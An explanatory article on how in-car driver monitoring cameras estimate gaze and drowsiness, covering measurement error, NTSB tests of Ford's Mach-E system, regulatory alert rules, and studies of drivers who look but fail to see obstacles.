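The direction of a driver's gaze depends on the direction of her head and the direction of her eyes within it. If she turns her head 10 degrees to the right and her eyes another 20 degrees, she is looking about 30 degrees to the right. She could also look there by turning only her head or only her eyes. Software that measured only her head would report 10, 30 and 0 degrees in these three cases, although her gaze direction is the same.

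Some drivers turn their heads a lot to look around, while others mostly move their eyes. In *'Owl' and 'Lizard'* (2016), Fridman and colleagues compared these two groups, which they called owls and lizards. Adding eye direction to head pose made little difference to how well software could classify where the owls were looking, but it helped considerably with the lizards. A system that relied on head pose would therefore monitor some drivers much better than others.

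*What Do You See in Vehicle?* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that people prefer to move their eyes rather than their heads when the target is within about 20 degrees of straight ahead. In many cars the instrument panel is within that range, so a driver can read it with almost the same head pose as when watching the road. This is also why the Delft team, which had only head angles, could not reliably work out what its drivers were looking at.

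UN rules for Level 2 cars require the system to detect the driver's gaze. Deans and colleagues note that the system may use head posture when it cannot determine gaze, or when head posture shows inattention sooner.

### Measuring gaze from the pupil and a reflection

The older, geometric way to measure gaze uses an infrared lamp, which makes a small bright reflection on the cornea, the clear curved front of the eye. When the eye rotates, the reflection moves less than the pupil does, so the gap between the reflection and the centre of the pupil shows how far the eye has turned. When the head shifts slightly to one side, the reflection and the pupil move together, so the gap hardly changes.

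If the lamp is close to the camera, the gap between the centre of the pupil and the lamp's reflection in the cornea is roughly *K* sin *θ*, where *θ* is the angle between the eye's axis and the direction of the camera, and *K* is the distance from the pupil to the centre of the cornea's curve, about 4.2 millimetres in a typical eye. Turning the eye 4.1 degrees away from the camera opens a gap of only 0.3 millimetres. The in-car camera that Cheng and colleagues used produces pictures 1,280 pixels wide. If such a picture covers half a metre at the driver's face, each pixel covers about 0.4 millimetres, so the gap is less than one pixel wide. Software can measure such small shifts by fitting a curve to the entire edge of the pupil, but it needs a sharp picture of the eye.

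The line of sight also differs slightly from the axis through the pupil, because the part of the retina with the sharpest vision lies a few degrees to one side, by an amount that varies from person to person. Laboratory eye trackers correct for this with a calibration in which each person looks at several known points. In *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) say that geometric methods are highly accurate in theory, but that this cumbersome calibration and the special hardware have limited their use in ordinary cars.

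Calibration can make gaze measurements much more accurate. In a small experiment, Engel and Flohr (2026, *From Laboratory to Road*) had one driver wear eye-tracking glasses on the road, look at other vehicles' number plates and say aloud which vehicle they had chosen. Across 41 such moments, the glasses were wrong by 4.58 degrees on average. A single correction, calculated from indoor recordings, reduced the average error to 1.10 degrees and improved all 41 measurements. Most of the original error was therefore a constant offset, which calibration can remove.

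That offset changed between sessions, so one calibration would not have been enough. It came mainly from the way the glasses sat on the driver's face, a problem that a camera fixed to the car avoids. But a car camera still has to account for differences in drivers' eyes and seating positions, and few drivers would agree to look at a series of dots before every journey. A car could instead correct its estimates on the assumption that a driver on a straight road looks mostly ahead. EU rules allow distraction warning systems up to a minute of driving to calibrate themselves, according to Deans and colleagues. If the driver spends that minute looking at a phone, the correction could start out wrong.

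### Learning gaze from examples

The newer method uses a neural network to estimate the horizontal and vertical angles of the driver's gaze from a picture of the face or eyes. Developers train the network on pictures for which they already know the direction of gaze, adjusting it repeatedly until its estimates come close to the correct angles.

Collecting those pictures in a car is laborious. Cheng and colleagues stuck numbered targets around a car's interior and pointed an infrared camera at the driver's seat from behind the steering wheel. Each of 125 people looked at every target for three seconds and said its number aloud. They did this once moving only their eyes if they could, once turning their heads, and once however they liked. The researchers had measured the targets' positions with a second camera, so they could calculate the correct gaze direction as a line from the centre of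 the face to the target. The sessions produced about 44,700 pictures.

Neural networks can use the whole face, so they can estimate gaze even without a clear reflection on the cornea. Cao and colleagues' network divides the picture into a 14 by 14 grid of patches and compares patches from different parts of the face. It also adjusts its estimate for head pose, because eyes centred in their sockets point wherever the head is facing, whether that is the road or the passenger.

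However, a network may do badly with pictures unlike those it learned from. Cao and colleagues report average gaze errors for three collections of pictures, none of which shows people driving. The errors were 4.06 and 4.23 degrees on two collections of indoor pictures, but 10.52 degrees on the third, which has a much wider range of head positions.

Errors are also fairly large in cars. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LISA*, tested a new network on Cheng and colleagues' pictures, always using people who were not in its training data. Its average error was 7.05 degrees, and the error was more than 8 degrees in a third of the pictures. On a second collection, recorded during driving, the average was 5.39 degrees. Ma and colleagues describe their accuracy as state of the art, but they did not compare it with the best version of Cheng and colleagues' network, which had an error of 6.71 degrees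 on the same pictures two years earlier.

Combining the two methods makes sense in a car. A network is good at finding the face, eyelids and pupils in a poor picture, and geometry can then give a precise angle if the pupil and reflection are clear. When glare hides the reflection, the network can estimate the angle from the rest of the face. Carmakers publish little about how their systems combine the methods or how well they do it.

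### From an angle to a gaze zone

A monitoring system usually has to identify only the gaze zone, the part of the car the driver is looking at, and rarely needs the exact angle. The software extends a line from the eyes in the estimated direction and checks which part of the car the line meets. Ford's zones include the windscreen, the instrument panel, the upper and lower parts of the centre console, the side windows and the footwells. According to the NTSB, Ford's system classes drivers as attentive only when their gaze is in the windscreen zone.

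Many of the mistakes come from confusing neighbouring zones. Cheng and colleagues divided their car into nine zones, and their best network assigned about four in five pictures correctly. It scored 97% for the left-hand mirror, which is far from the other zones, but only 42% for the rear-view mirror, which is small and surrounded by windscreen. Some errors are harmless, such as confusing the left and right halves of the windscreen. Confusing the bottom of the windscreen with the top of the instrument panel is more serious, because the system can then classify a distracted driver as attentive.

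Systems can also attach a confidence score to each estimate. Suppose a system's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and it estimates that the driver is looking 2 degrees above the lower edge of the windscreen. There is then about a 16% chance that the driver is looking below that edge. The score should be lower if a hand covers one eye or the landmarks fit the model face badly.

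*Context-Aware Causal Gaze Forecasting for Human-Vehicle Interaction During In-Cabin Tracking Dropouts* (2026) points out that most research assumes the camera can see at least part of the eyes, whereas a real tracker can lose the head altogether and return no valid gaze. The car then has to either treat the driver as inattentive or wait for the face to reappear.

### How far off is four degrees?

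The NTSB gives the maximum error of Ford's camera as 4.1 degrees. At a distance *D*, an error of *θ* degrees moves the estimated point of gaze sideways by *D* tan *θ*. In the NTSB's test, the lower edge of the windscreen was 36 inches (91 centimetres) from the driver's eyes, so an error of 4.1 degrees moved the estimated point by 2.6 inches. At 50 metres, the same error moves it by about 3.6 metres, roughly the width of an American motorway lane.

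| Error | What it describes | Distance off at 91 cm | Distance off at 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10° | Average for Engel and Flohr's glasses, after correction | 1.8 cm | 1.0 m |
| 4.1° | Maximum for Ford's camera | 6.6 cm | 3.6 m |
| 7.05° | Average for Ma and colleagues' network | 11 cm | 6.2 m |
| 16.41° | Average for Cheng and colleagues' best network when people wore sunglasses | 27 cm | 14.7 m |

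With an error of a few centimetres, a system can usually tell whether a driver is looking at the windscreen or the centre screen, but not which vehicle the driver is looking at. A car 1.8 metres wide spans only about 2 degrees at 50 metres, so a driver looking straight at a stopped car and one looking at the next lane could produce the same reading. Researchers try to narrow this down by matching gaze with a second camera's view of the road, but this still relies on the same uncertain gaze angle.

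Ford's maximum error of 4.1 degrees is lower than the research networks' average errors, but Ford's camera is not necessarily better. The NTSB does not describe how the figure was measured, and it may apply only to good conditions and to drivers facing roughly forwards. The networks' averages include people wearing glasses or masks and people looking as far round as the passenger-side mirror.

### The phone above the steering wheel

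Even a perfectly measured gaze direction does not show what the driver is looking at, because several objects can lie along the same line. After the Philadelphia crash, the NTSB tested whether looking at a phone could go undetected for this reason.

Investigators used a parked 2022 Mach-E at a Ford site in Michigan, with a screen showing the monitoring system's live output. They adjusted the steering column and the test driver's position to match the picture the camera had saved two seconds before the crash. The driver then looked at a series of points, and the investigators noted which zone the system reported for each. They had put markers on both sides of the car, just above and below the lower edge of the windscreen zone. Each marker was at least 2.6 inches from the edge, so the camera's known error could not explain a wrong result.

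| Where the driver looked | No phone | Phone held horizontally | Phone held upright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windscreen, left and right markers | Windscreen | Windscreen | Windscreen |
| Just below the windscreen, right | Instruments | Instruments | Instruments |
| Just below the windscreen, left | Instruments | Alternated between instruments and windscreen | Instruments |
| Top of the steering wheel | Instruments | Not tested | Not tested |
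| The phone | Not tested | Windscreen | Windscreen |

The system correctly classified a look at the top of the steering wheel as off the road. But when the driver held a phone there and looked at it, the system reported that the driver was looking at the windscreen. The phone was 6 inches long and stuck up above the wheel, so the line from the driver's eyes to its screen continued through the windscreen to the road. The system measured the direction of the driver's gaze well enough, but could not detect that it stopped at the phone. The camera faced the driver from the steering column, so it could not record what was between the top of the wheel and the windscreen.

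The one inconsistent result was at the lower left, where the horizontal phone was in the way. The driver had to move his head a good deal to see the marker, and the reported zone alternated, even though he was cooperating and the car was parked.

This test involved one man, three inches taller than the Philadelphia driver, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often. A more accurate version of the same measurement would not solve it. In principle, software could compare the two eyes, which turn inwards to focus on something close. Each eye turns in by about 3.6 degrees for a phone half a metre away, and hardly at all for a car 50 metres ahead. Because 3.6 degrees is less than the 4.1-degree error, the software would have to measure each eye considerably more precisely than Ford's maximum implies. It might be simpler to mount a camera elsewhere to record the phone itself.

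### Sunglasses, light, posture and different faces

Sunglasses cause the largest errors. Cheng and colleagues' best network had an average error of 6.63 degrees without glasses, 6.77 degrees with glasses and 16.41 degrees with sunglasses. Part of this increase may come from a shortage of examples, because only a few of the 125 people wore sunglasses. But some lenses also block infrared, which prevents the camera from recording the eyes. According to Deans and colleagues, the manual for Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system warns that the system will not work if the driver wears infrared-blocking, extremely dark or polarising lenses. Cadillac's manual says that sunglasses, hats and some clothing may interfere with the Super Cruise camera.

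When a driver's eyes are hidden, a system may rely on the direction of the head instead, without making this obvious. *SGAP-Gaze* (2026) describes a network that estimates where in the road scene a driver is looking, and reports that the network relied mainly on head direction in its failure cases. A driver who wears dark glasses and moves only the eyes is therefore especially hard to monitor. The network made its larger errors mostly when drivers looked towards the edges of the scene.

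Other conditions have smaller effects. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the average error was 7.20 degrees with glasses and 6.76 without, 7.54 with a face mask and 6.92 without, and 7.12 outdoors and 6.06 in a garage. Light also changes the size of the pupil, which widens in a tunnel and shrinks in sunlight, and this can shift its apparent centre. In Engel and Flohr's indoor tests, changes in brightness made repeated measurements of the same target 40 to 50% more scattered.

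Some drivers report that changes in posture trigger false alerts. Cox and colleagues surveyed 3,475 owners of Subarus with a monitoring camera. Of these, 595 said they had received alerts when they were not distracted and had rarely or never been looking away. The most common explanation, given by 31% of this group, was that they had been shifting in their seats, while 13% said they had been touching their face or head. Both would disturb the landmarks. But drivers may misremember where they were looking, and fewer than 2% of the owners Subaru invited completed the survey. Of the respondents who used the system, 84% agreed that it could accurately detect when they were looking at the road.

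Deans and colleagues list skin colour, narrow eye openings and facial hair among the features that can make a face harder to track. According to its instructions, one system that drivers can fit themselves does not work for people with one eye, white eyebrows, or rough scars or wrinkles around the eyebrows, which would exclude many older drivers. Research data also lack older drivers. Nobody in Cheng and colleagues' collection was over 50, whereas most of the Subaru owners in the survey were over 60.

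Suppliers and fleet operators told Deans and colleagues that cameras had improved greatly in the previous two to three years, partly because developers had far more pictures to train them on. This is plausible, but the review found no published accuracy results from a standard test for any system on the market. Buyers therefore cannot check the claim, and nobody outside the industry can say which carmaker's camera works best when the driver wears sunglasses.

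### What the steering wheel can add

A torque sensor avoids these problems because it works in any light and with any face. It helps check that a driver could steer immediately, but it can be wrong. Two hands resting evenly on the wheel may barely twist it, so the car may warn a driver who is holding the wheel properly. A touch sensor in the rim avoids this mistake.

Neither sensor measures gaze. The Philadelphia driver's forearms were resting on the wheel, and a torque sensor might well have registered them as hands. Ford uses the camera and the torque sensor together in its hands-on mode, but only the camera in hands-free mode once the system is running.

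### Eyelids and drowsiness

The landmarks that help locate the eyes can also show how far the eyes are open. Software tracks the ratio of the height of the opening between the eyelids to the width of the eye from picture to picture. A normal blink lasts a few tenths of a second. As people get drowsy, they blink more slowly and their eyes stay closed for a larger share of the time. Subaru's system uses both the length of each closure and the percentage of time the eyes are closed, according to Cox and colleagues.

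This is easier than measuring gaze in one respect, because the software does not need to find the pupil. But the upper eyelid also drops when a driver looks down at the instruments, and some people's eyes are naturally narrow, so the software needs a baseline for each driver. Of the Subaru owners who had received a drowsiness alert, 81% said they had received one when they were not drowsy, though some may have been sleepier than they realised.

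Laboratory results look better. Deans and colleagues cite accuracies between 72% and almost 100% for detecting drowsiness from images, but many of the underlying tests used people who were only acting, for example by pretending to yawn.

Tracking the eyelids is especially useful in a partially automated car, because the steering can't be used to detect drowsiness while the automation is on. But the NTSB reports that Ford designed the Mach-E's camera system to detect only distraction. It would not warn a driver who was becoming drowsy with BlueCruise on until his gaze left the road.

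## How does the car decide that a driver is not paying attention?

A driver monitoring system estimates several times a second which gaze zone the driver is looking at. Attentive drivers also look away from the road, so a single estimate cannot show inattention. The car therefore needs a decision rule that combines estimates over time. Some rules limit how long one glance away from the road can last, and others limit the total time spent looking away.

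The San Antonio crash makes a good test of these rules, because the Ford recorded its driver's gaze for the last five seconds. The NTSB lists these glances:

| Seconds before impact | Where the driver looked | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Centre screen | 1.4 s |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 s |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Centre screen | 1.6 s |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 s |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Centre screen | 1.0 s |
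| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 s |

In the last five seconds before impact, the driver looked at the screen for four seconds and at the road for one. The only earlier evidence of where he was looking is the two alerts, which came 29 and 8 seconds before impact, each after he had looked away from the road for at least five seconds. Nobody knows where he looked for most of the time between the alerts, or in the three seconds after the second one.

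### A limit on one long glance

The simplest method is a timer that starts when the driver's eyes leave the road and resets when they return. The car gives an alert if the timer reaches a set limit. On the Mach-E, the limit is five seconds, and a look at the road of only 0.2 seconds usually resets the timer.

In the last five seconds, the San Antonio driver's longest look away was 1.6 seconds, so the timer never came close to its limit. NHTSA recommends that carmakers design in-car devices so that no single glance needs to last more than two seconds. Even a timer set to two seconds would not have triggered, because all three of his looks at the screen were shorter.

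The table compares Ford's limits with those in three sets of rules. Euro NCAP, the European safety rating programme for new cars, sets its limits in the *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026). The EU's distraction warning rule applies whether or not the car is steering itself, and UN Regulation 171 covers Level 2 systems.

| Rule | Limit on one look away | Limit on repeated looks away |
|---|---|---|
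| Ford Mach-E, 2022 | 5 s | None |
| Euro NCAP | 3 to 4 s | 10 s in any 30 s, or another method the carmaker proposes |
| EU distraction warning | 6 s at 20 to 50 km/h, 3.5 s above that | None |
| UN Regulation 171 | 5 s | Carmaker must have a method, but the rule sets no figure |

The EU limit is shorter at higher speeds because the car travels further during a glance of the same length. At 50 km/h, a car covers 83 metres in six seconds. At 130 km/h, it covers 126 metres in 3.5 seconds, so even under the shorter limit the driver can travel further without looking at the road.

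Under UNECE's Regulation 171, a car must give a stronger alert if the driver is still looking away three seconds after the first alert. Within five seconds of the stronger alert it must tell the driver to take over the steering, and within ten seconds it must begin to stop. A driver who keeps looking away could therefore travel for 18 seconds, or 600 metres at 120 km/h, before the car begins to stop.

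### Adding up short glances

A second kind of rule adds up the time the driver has spent looking away from the road over a recent period, and the car gives an alert when the total reaches a limit. In Euro NCAP's version, the limit is 10 seconds within the last 30. This rule can detect a driver who keeps looking back and forth between the road and a screen, even if every glance is short.

The NTSB calculates that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That figure appears slightly too high, because it includes the whole glance that led to the first alert. The alert came 29 seconds before impact, so only the last second of that glance falls within the final 30 seconds. The records support a total of 10 to 13 seconds, plus any time he looked away when nothing was recording his gaze.

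Even the lowest total reaches Euro NCAP's limit. By the second alert, eight seconds before impact, the two long glances had added up to at least ten seconds within a 30-second period, and the total would have stayed at or above ten seconds until the crash.

This result depends on whether a look at the road can reset the total. The NTSB says Euro NCAP's rule resets it after two seconds of looking at the road, and *EURONCAP 3 2022 Safe Driving*, a set of online notes, quotes the same figure from an earlier protocol. But the definition in Euro NCAP's *Driver Engagement* (2025), the edition the NTSB cites, gives no number. Both that edition and the 2026 edition require a look long enough for the driver to "fully interpret the road situation". Under Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), carmakers declare the reset time they use, and testers keep their looks at the road shorter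 than that.

With a two-second reset, the rule might have missed the San Antonio driver's distraction. He had at least 13 seconds between the two long glances and may well have watched the road for two of those seconds. He could have done so again after the second alert, and the total at impact would then have been no more than five seconds.

### Percent road centre

Researchers often use a related measure called percent road centre, which is the share of gaze that falls near the middle of the road ahead:

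percent road centre = 100 × (gaze readings near the road centre) / (all valid gaze readings)

One measure of attention is the share of a driver's gaze that falls close to the direction in which the driver looks most often, usually within about 8 degrees. Researchers often calculate this share over a minute, and a low value suggests visual distraction.

A measure that averages over a minute can hide a few dangerous seconds. In the San Antonio driver's last five seconds, percent road centre was at most 20%. Over the last minute, it could have been as high as 77%, because the recorded glances away from the road total only 14 seconds if each long one lasted five seconds. That is slightly above the 74% of glance time that Gaspar and Carney's Autopilot drivers gave to the road ahead on their commutes.

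### A buffer that drains and refills

Katja Kircher and Christer Ahlström, at the Swedish National Road and Transport Research Institute, designed a rule called AttenD that gives more weight to recent glances. It represents the driver's attention as a buffer, *B*, which holds up to two seconds:

- While the driver looks away, *B* falls by one second per second.
- When the driver looks back, *B* stays the same for 0.1 seconds, then rises by one second per second until it reaches 2.
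- When *B* reaches zero, the car treats the driver as distracted.

The short delay allows for the time the eyes need to readjust to the road. A single two-second look away empties a full buffer, but several shorter looks can also empty it. If a driver looks away for one second, back for half a second, and then repeats the pattern, the buffer goes from 2 seconds to 1, then to 1.4, 0.4 and 0.8. It runs out 0.8 seconds into the next look away.

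If the San Antonio driver's buffer was full five seconds before impact, his first look at the screen would have reduced it to 0.6, and his 0.4-second look at the road would have raised it to 0.9. It would then have run out 0.9 seconds into his second look at the screen, 2.3 seconds before impact. If the buffer had started less than full, it would have run out sooner.

An alert 2.3 seconds before impact would probably have come too late to help, since drivers can take about that long to respond. But AttenD would also have detected the two earlier long glances sooner than Ford's timer did. The table shows when each rule would have been met, assuming both glances had lasted exactly five seconds when Ford's alerts sounded. If they had lasted eight seconds, the driver would have reached the limits on a single glance up to three seconds earlier.

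| Rule | During the long glances (seconds before impact) | During the last 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Ford's timer, or a 5-second timer under Regulation 171 | 29 and 8 | Not met |
| EU distraction warning | 30.5 and 9.5 | Not met |
| Euro NCAP, one look of 3 s | 31 and 10 | Not met |
| Euro NCAP, 10 s in 30 s, no reset | 8 at the latest | Still met |
| Euro NCAP, 10 s in 30 s, 2-second reset | Possibly met by 8 | Unknown |
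| AttenD | 32 and 11 | Met 2.3 s before impact at the latest |

An alert 11 seconds before impact would have come about 367 metres from the Honda, just after the Honda came into view and 100 metres earlier than Ford's second alert. But that alert still left enough room to stop, and the driver was looking at the screen again within three seconds. Ford's system then gave no further alert while he looked away for four of the last five seconds, which probably mattered more than the timing of the second alert.

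### How long must the driver look back at the road?

The reset time greatly affects how much a driver can look away without an alert. With Ford's timer, a driver could spend about 96% of the time looking away by repeatedly looking away for just under five seconds and back for 0.2 seconds. AttenD would limit this to just under half, because every second away takes slightly more than a second to recover. A strict limit of 10 seconds in 30 allows a driver to look away for a third of the time. Adding a two-second reset raises that share to almost 80%, even with a three-second limit on each glance, because each two-second look at the road resets the count.

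A 0.2-second look is too short to be good evidence that a driver has checked the road. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which participants watched brief driving clips, half of which contained a hazard. Younger participants needed about 0.25 seconds to detect hazards with 80% accuracy, and older ones about 0.45 seconds. In a second study, only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, and participants missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. Drivers on a quiet motorway also rarely expect a hazard, and a stopped car in the distance is less obvious than a vehicle cutting in.

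A very short reset also makes the timer sensitive to measurement errors. Ford's system recorded gaze five times a second, so one wrong reading could look like a 0.2-second glance at the road. If 5% of off-road readings were wrongly recorded as on-road and the errors were independent, about 72% of five-second looks away would contain at least one false reset. Real errors tend to cluster, which would make the share smaller. Requiring several road readings in a row would reduce the problem either way.

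Regulation 171 also sets the minimum at 0.2 seconds, but it requires a "sufficient duration depending on the situation" and requires carmakers to address repeated short looks away, for example by making the driver look at the road for longer. If Ford's timer had ignored looks at the road shorter than a second, it would have kept running throughout the last five seconds before impact. But if it had started only at the beginning of that period, it would not have reached its limit until the moment of impact, so a longer reset works best with a shorter limit.

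### Missed lapses and false alarms

Shorter limits detect more lapses, and some evidence suggests that even fairly short glances away from the road are dangerous. The NTSB describes a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens in which a hazard appeared just as drivers looked back at the road, leaving them about 2.5 seconds to avoid a collision. After glances of more than 1.6 seconds, drivers took an average of two seconds to respond and crashed more often, while after glances of less than 1.1 seconds, they took 1.5 seconds and did not crash. These drivers were steering the car themselves, and the hazards were timed to be difficult, so the study does not establish a safe limit for partial automation.

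A limit of 1.6 seconds would produce many alerts, and even a two-second limit would trigger often. In a study by Morando and colleagues, 22% of Tesla drivers' looks down or to the centre of the dashboard lasted longer than two seconds with Autopilot on. At that rate, a driver who looked there 60 times an hour would get about 13 alerts an hour from a two-second limit, almost all of them with no hazard ahead.

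Some false alarms happen because the camera misjudges the gaze of a driver who is watching the road. Others happen when the driver has looked away, but at a moment when it seemed safe. Better cameras can reduce only the first kind. A driver may find both kinds equally annoying, and may start to ignore the alerts or try to turn them off.

To discourage excessive alerts, Euro NCAP has a test driver note irrelevant ones on public roads. It may withhold points if drivers are likely to find a system unacceptable. If a car can respond in other ways, Euro NCAP also allows it to stop giving distraction warnings for the rest of the journey once the driver has acknowledged the first one. This makes the system less annoying, but it could leave a persistently distracted driver without warnings.

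The car can also prepare for an emergency without alerting the driver. To earn Euro NCAP's points for this, the car must make its collision warning or emergency braking activate at least 0.2 seconds earlier when the driver is distracted, which gives it an extra 4.4 metres at 80 km/h. It must switch to this setting within a second of the driver looking away. A mistaken judgement about the driver does little harm here, because the car does not warn or brake unless it also detects a hazard. Earlier activation would not have helped in San Antonio, because the car did not identify the Honda as a hazard.

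### Mirrors and instruments

A rule that counts every look away from the windscreen would penalise good driving. A driver who is about to change lanes has to check the mirrors and look over a shoulder, which can take a few seconds. Ford's system counts mirror checks as looking away, but its five-second limit is long enough that they rarely cause an alert. They would cause more alerts under a shorter limit or a running total of time spent looking away. Drivers already check their mirrors less with Autopilot on, and alerts for mirror checks would give them another reason not to look.

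When a driver looks at a mirror or the speedometer, AttenD waits one second before it starts to drain the buffer, so a 1.5-second mirror check uses up only half a second of the buffer. Euro NCAP lets carmakers use a separate rule for glances related to driving. It gives no points for warning drivers about these glances, only for making the car's emergency systems more sensitive.

Under Regulation 171, carmakers specify which areas are relevant to driving and when. A mirror could therefore count as relevant during a lane change but not during a long stretch in one lane. The regulation never counts the instrument panel as relevant, whereas Euro NCAP and AttenD both treat looking at the speedometer as part of driving. Both approaches are defensible in a partially automated car, because the panel shows whether the automation is on but not what it has failed to detect.

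### Should the limit depend on the traffic?

All these limits are compromises, because a two-second glance away from the road can be harmless on an empty road and far too long near a junction. In 2017, Kircher and Ahlström proposed a different definition of attention, called minimum required attention. Drivers are attentive if they take in enough information to meet the demands of the situation, whatever else they are doing. By this definition, a driver who looks at a screen for two seconds on a clear road may still be attentive. Changing lanes without checking the mirrors counts as inattention, even if the driver looks straight ahead the whole time.

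This definition also avoids judging drivers by the outcome, because minimum required attention depends on what they needed to check, given what they could have known beforehand. Investigators can otherwise easily call a glance inattentive because a crash followed, although thousands of identical glances led to nothing. The definition is difficult to apply because somebody has to specify what drivers need to check in every kind of situation, and the car has to recognise which situation it is in.

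Euro NCAP's *Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) includes a limited version of this idea. When the car is both steering and controlling speed, a carmaker may extend a three-second limit on a single glance to as much as 4.5 seconds, provided that the limit varies with the conditions. For example, it might be shorter when pedestrians are nearby or when the car is three seconds or less from hitting the vehicle ahead. In at least one kind of demanding situation, the limit must be as strict as in manual driving.

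This should reduce unnecessary alerts, but it has a serious weakness in silent failures, because the car can shorten the limit only for hazards it has detected. A driver's attention matters most when the car has missed one. On the quiet road in San Antonio, a system like this might have given the driver more time to look away as he approached the Honda. Even if the car had detected the Honda, three seconds would have left him about 100 metres, too little to respond and stop at that speed.

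The limit on looking away from the road would be safer if it depended on things that can be established without detecting the hazard, such as the car's speed, darkness and the system's known weaknesses. Ford, for example, could require drivers to look at the road more often above 65 mph, where the Mach-E's cruise control does not respond to stationary vehicles. Drivers would then get more alerts on fast, quiet roads, where they may feel they need them least.

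### Eyelids and drowsiness

Drowsiness needs a separate rule, because a drowsy driver may keep facing the road. A common measure is PERCLOS, the percentage of time that the eyes are at least 80% closed:

PERCLOS = 100 × (time with the eyes at least 80% closed) / (total time measured)

If a driver's eyes are that far closed for nine seconds in a minute, PERCLOS is 15%. Researchers usually measure it over a minute or more so that ordinary blinks have little effect. This makes it useful for detecting gradual drowsiness but too slow to catch a driver who suddenly falls asleep.

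Euro NCAP treats a single eye closure of one to two seconds as a microsleep and one of three seconds or more as sleep. A car may classify the driver as unresponsive if their eyes stay closed for six seconds or if they do not look back at the road within three seconds of a distraction warning.

Ford's camera took one picture of the San Antonio driver, two seconds before impact, in which his left eye seems to be closed and his right eye partly open. The NTSB found no evidence that he was tired. He was looking down at the centre screen, which would have lowered his eyelids, and he may also have been blinking.

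## Can gaze show what a driver has perceived?

A monitoring camera measures where a driver's eyes point. To judge whether the driver knows about a hazard, a car would also have to work out which object the driver is looking at, and whether he has noticed it and understood what it means. At a junction, for example, a driver whose eyes point through the windscreen may be looking at a cyclist or at the shop sign behind her. If he is looking at the cyclist, he may be too absorbed in a phone call to notice her, or he may notice her and assume the car will slow down.

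### Looking without seeing

Inattentional blindness is a failure to notice something in plain view because attention is on something else. In the best-known demonstration (Simons and Chabris, 1999), people counted the passes in a film of a ball game, and about half of them failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking among the players. Some of those viewers may have been looking at another part of the screen. Drew, Võ and Wolfe checked this with an eye tracker in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013). They asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules, and put a small picture of a gorilla in the scans. Twenty of the radiologists did not report the gorilla, though most of them had looked straight at it.

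In a 2003 driving simulator study, Strayer, Drews and Johnston similarly found that drivers talking on a hands-free phone later recognised far fewer of the billboards they had looked at than drivers who were not talking. This was a memory test, so the drivers may have noticed some of the billboards and then forgotten them, whereas a driver who notices a braking car only needs to remember it long enough to brake.

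Crash investigators use the term "looked but failed to see" when a driver pulls out in front of someone, often a cyclist or motorcyclist, and says they had checked the road. The category relies largely on the driver's own account, and a driver who never looked has an obvious reason to say they did. Psychologists at the University of Nottingham have suggested that some of these drivers see the motorcycle but forget it while checking the other direction.

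Gorillas and billboards may be unusually easy to miss because they have nothing to do with the viewer's task, whereas a driver supervising the automation should be watching for obstacles in the lane.

### Drivers who hit the obstacle in front of them

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on automated driving, on a Swedish test track. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that steered itself and followed a lead car at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic. After 30 minutes, the lead car swerved around either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag in the lane.

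For the first 30 drivers, the car braked by itself. They got brief instructions to supervise the car but no reminders to watch the road. More than a third looked away for over eight seconds at a time, one was asleep when the obstacle appeared, and only one started steering before the car braked.

The other 76 drivers had to avoid the obstacle themselves, because the car neither braked nor warned them about it. They knew more about their role, since 16 had read a two-page manual on the system's limits and 60 had been given half an hour of training in which they were told that the car does not detect objects in the road. All 76 received reminders if they looked away for too long, and 30 were also reminded to hold the wheel.

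| Preparation | Reminders | Obstacle | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Eyes on road | Garbage bag | 16 | 5 |
| Training | Eyes on road | Garbage bag | 15 | 4 |
| Training | Eyes on road | Inflatable car | 15 | 3 |
| Training | Eyes on road, hands on wheel | Garbage bag | 15 | 4 |
| Training | Eyes on road, hands on wheel | Inflatable car | 15 | 5 |

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the obstacle. Differences between the groups were not statistically significant, but with 15 or 16 drivers in each, only a very large difference would have been significant. Still, the result shows that training and reminders together are not enough to prevent such crashes.

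The reminders got drivers to look at the road. Between 15 and 10 seconds before the obstacle, drivers who received them looked ahead 93% of the time, compared with 76% in the group without reminders. The five drivers who crashed after reading the manual looked ahead throughout the last five seconds. In the groups that had to hold the wheel, seven of the nine drivers who crashed had their hands on it.

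Victor and colleagues explain the crashes by what the drivers expected. After half an hour of smooth driving, the drivers who crashed believed the car would deal with the obstacle. One said, "I thought the car would steer away from the bag." On a scale from 1 to 7, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the obstacle. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, a closer analysis of the same 76 drivers, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) report that 95% of those who crashed had expected the automation to act. In Endsley's terms, these drivers failed at projection, the last of her three levels of awareness.

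Pipkorn and colleagues also timed each driver's reactions from video. Drivers showed surprise earlier at the inflatable car than at the smaller garbage bag, but they did not steer earlier. Noticing the obstacle sooner evidently did not make them act sooner, which fits the explanation based on expectation.

### How much had these drivers seen?

According to Pipkorn and colleagues, the drivers could first see the obstacle about 11 seconds before the car would reach it, at a distance of 206 metres. About three seconds later the lead car hid it again, and it was not fully visible until 2.5 seconds before impact.

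Of the 21 drivers who crashed, ten said they had not noticed the obstacle before the lead car swerved, and one was unsure. The video shows that all 11 had their eyes on the road during the first view of the obstacle. This may be inattentional blindness, but the analysts recorded only whether a driver's eyes were on the road, so nobody knows whether these drivers looked at the obstacle itself. A garbage bag 80 centimetres wide spans less than a quarter of a degree from 206 metres away, so a driver could easily look down the road without looking directly at it.

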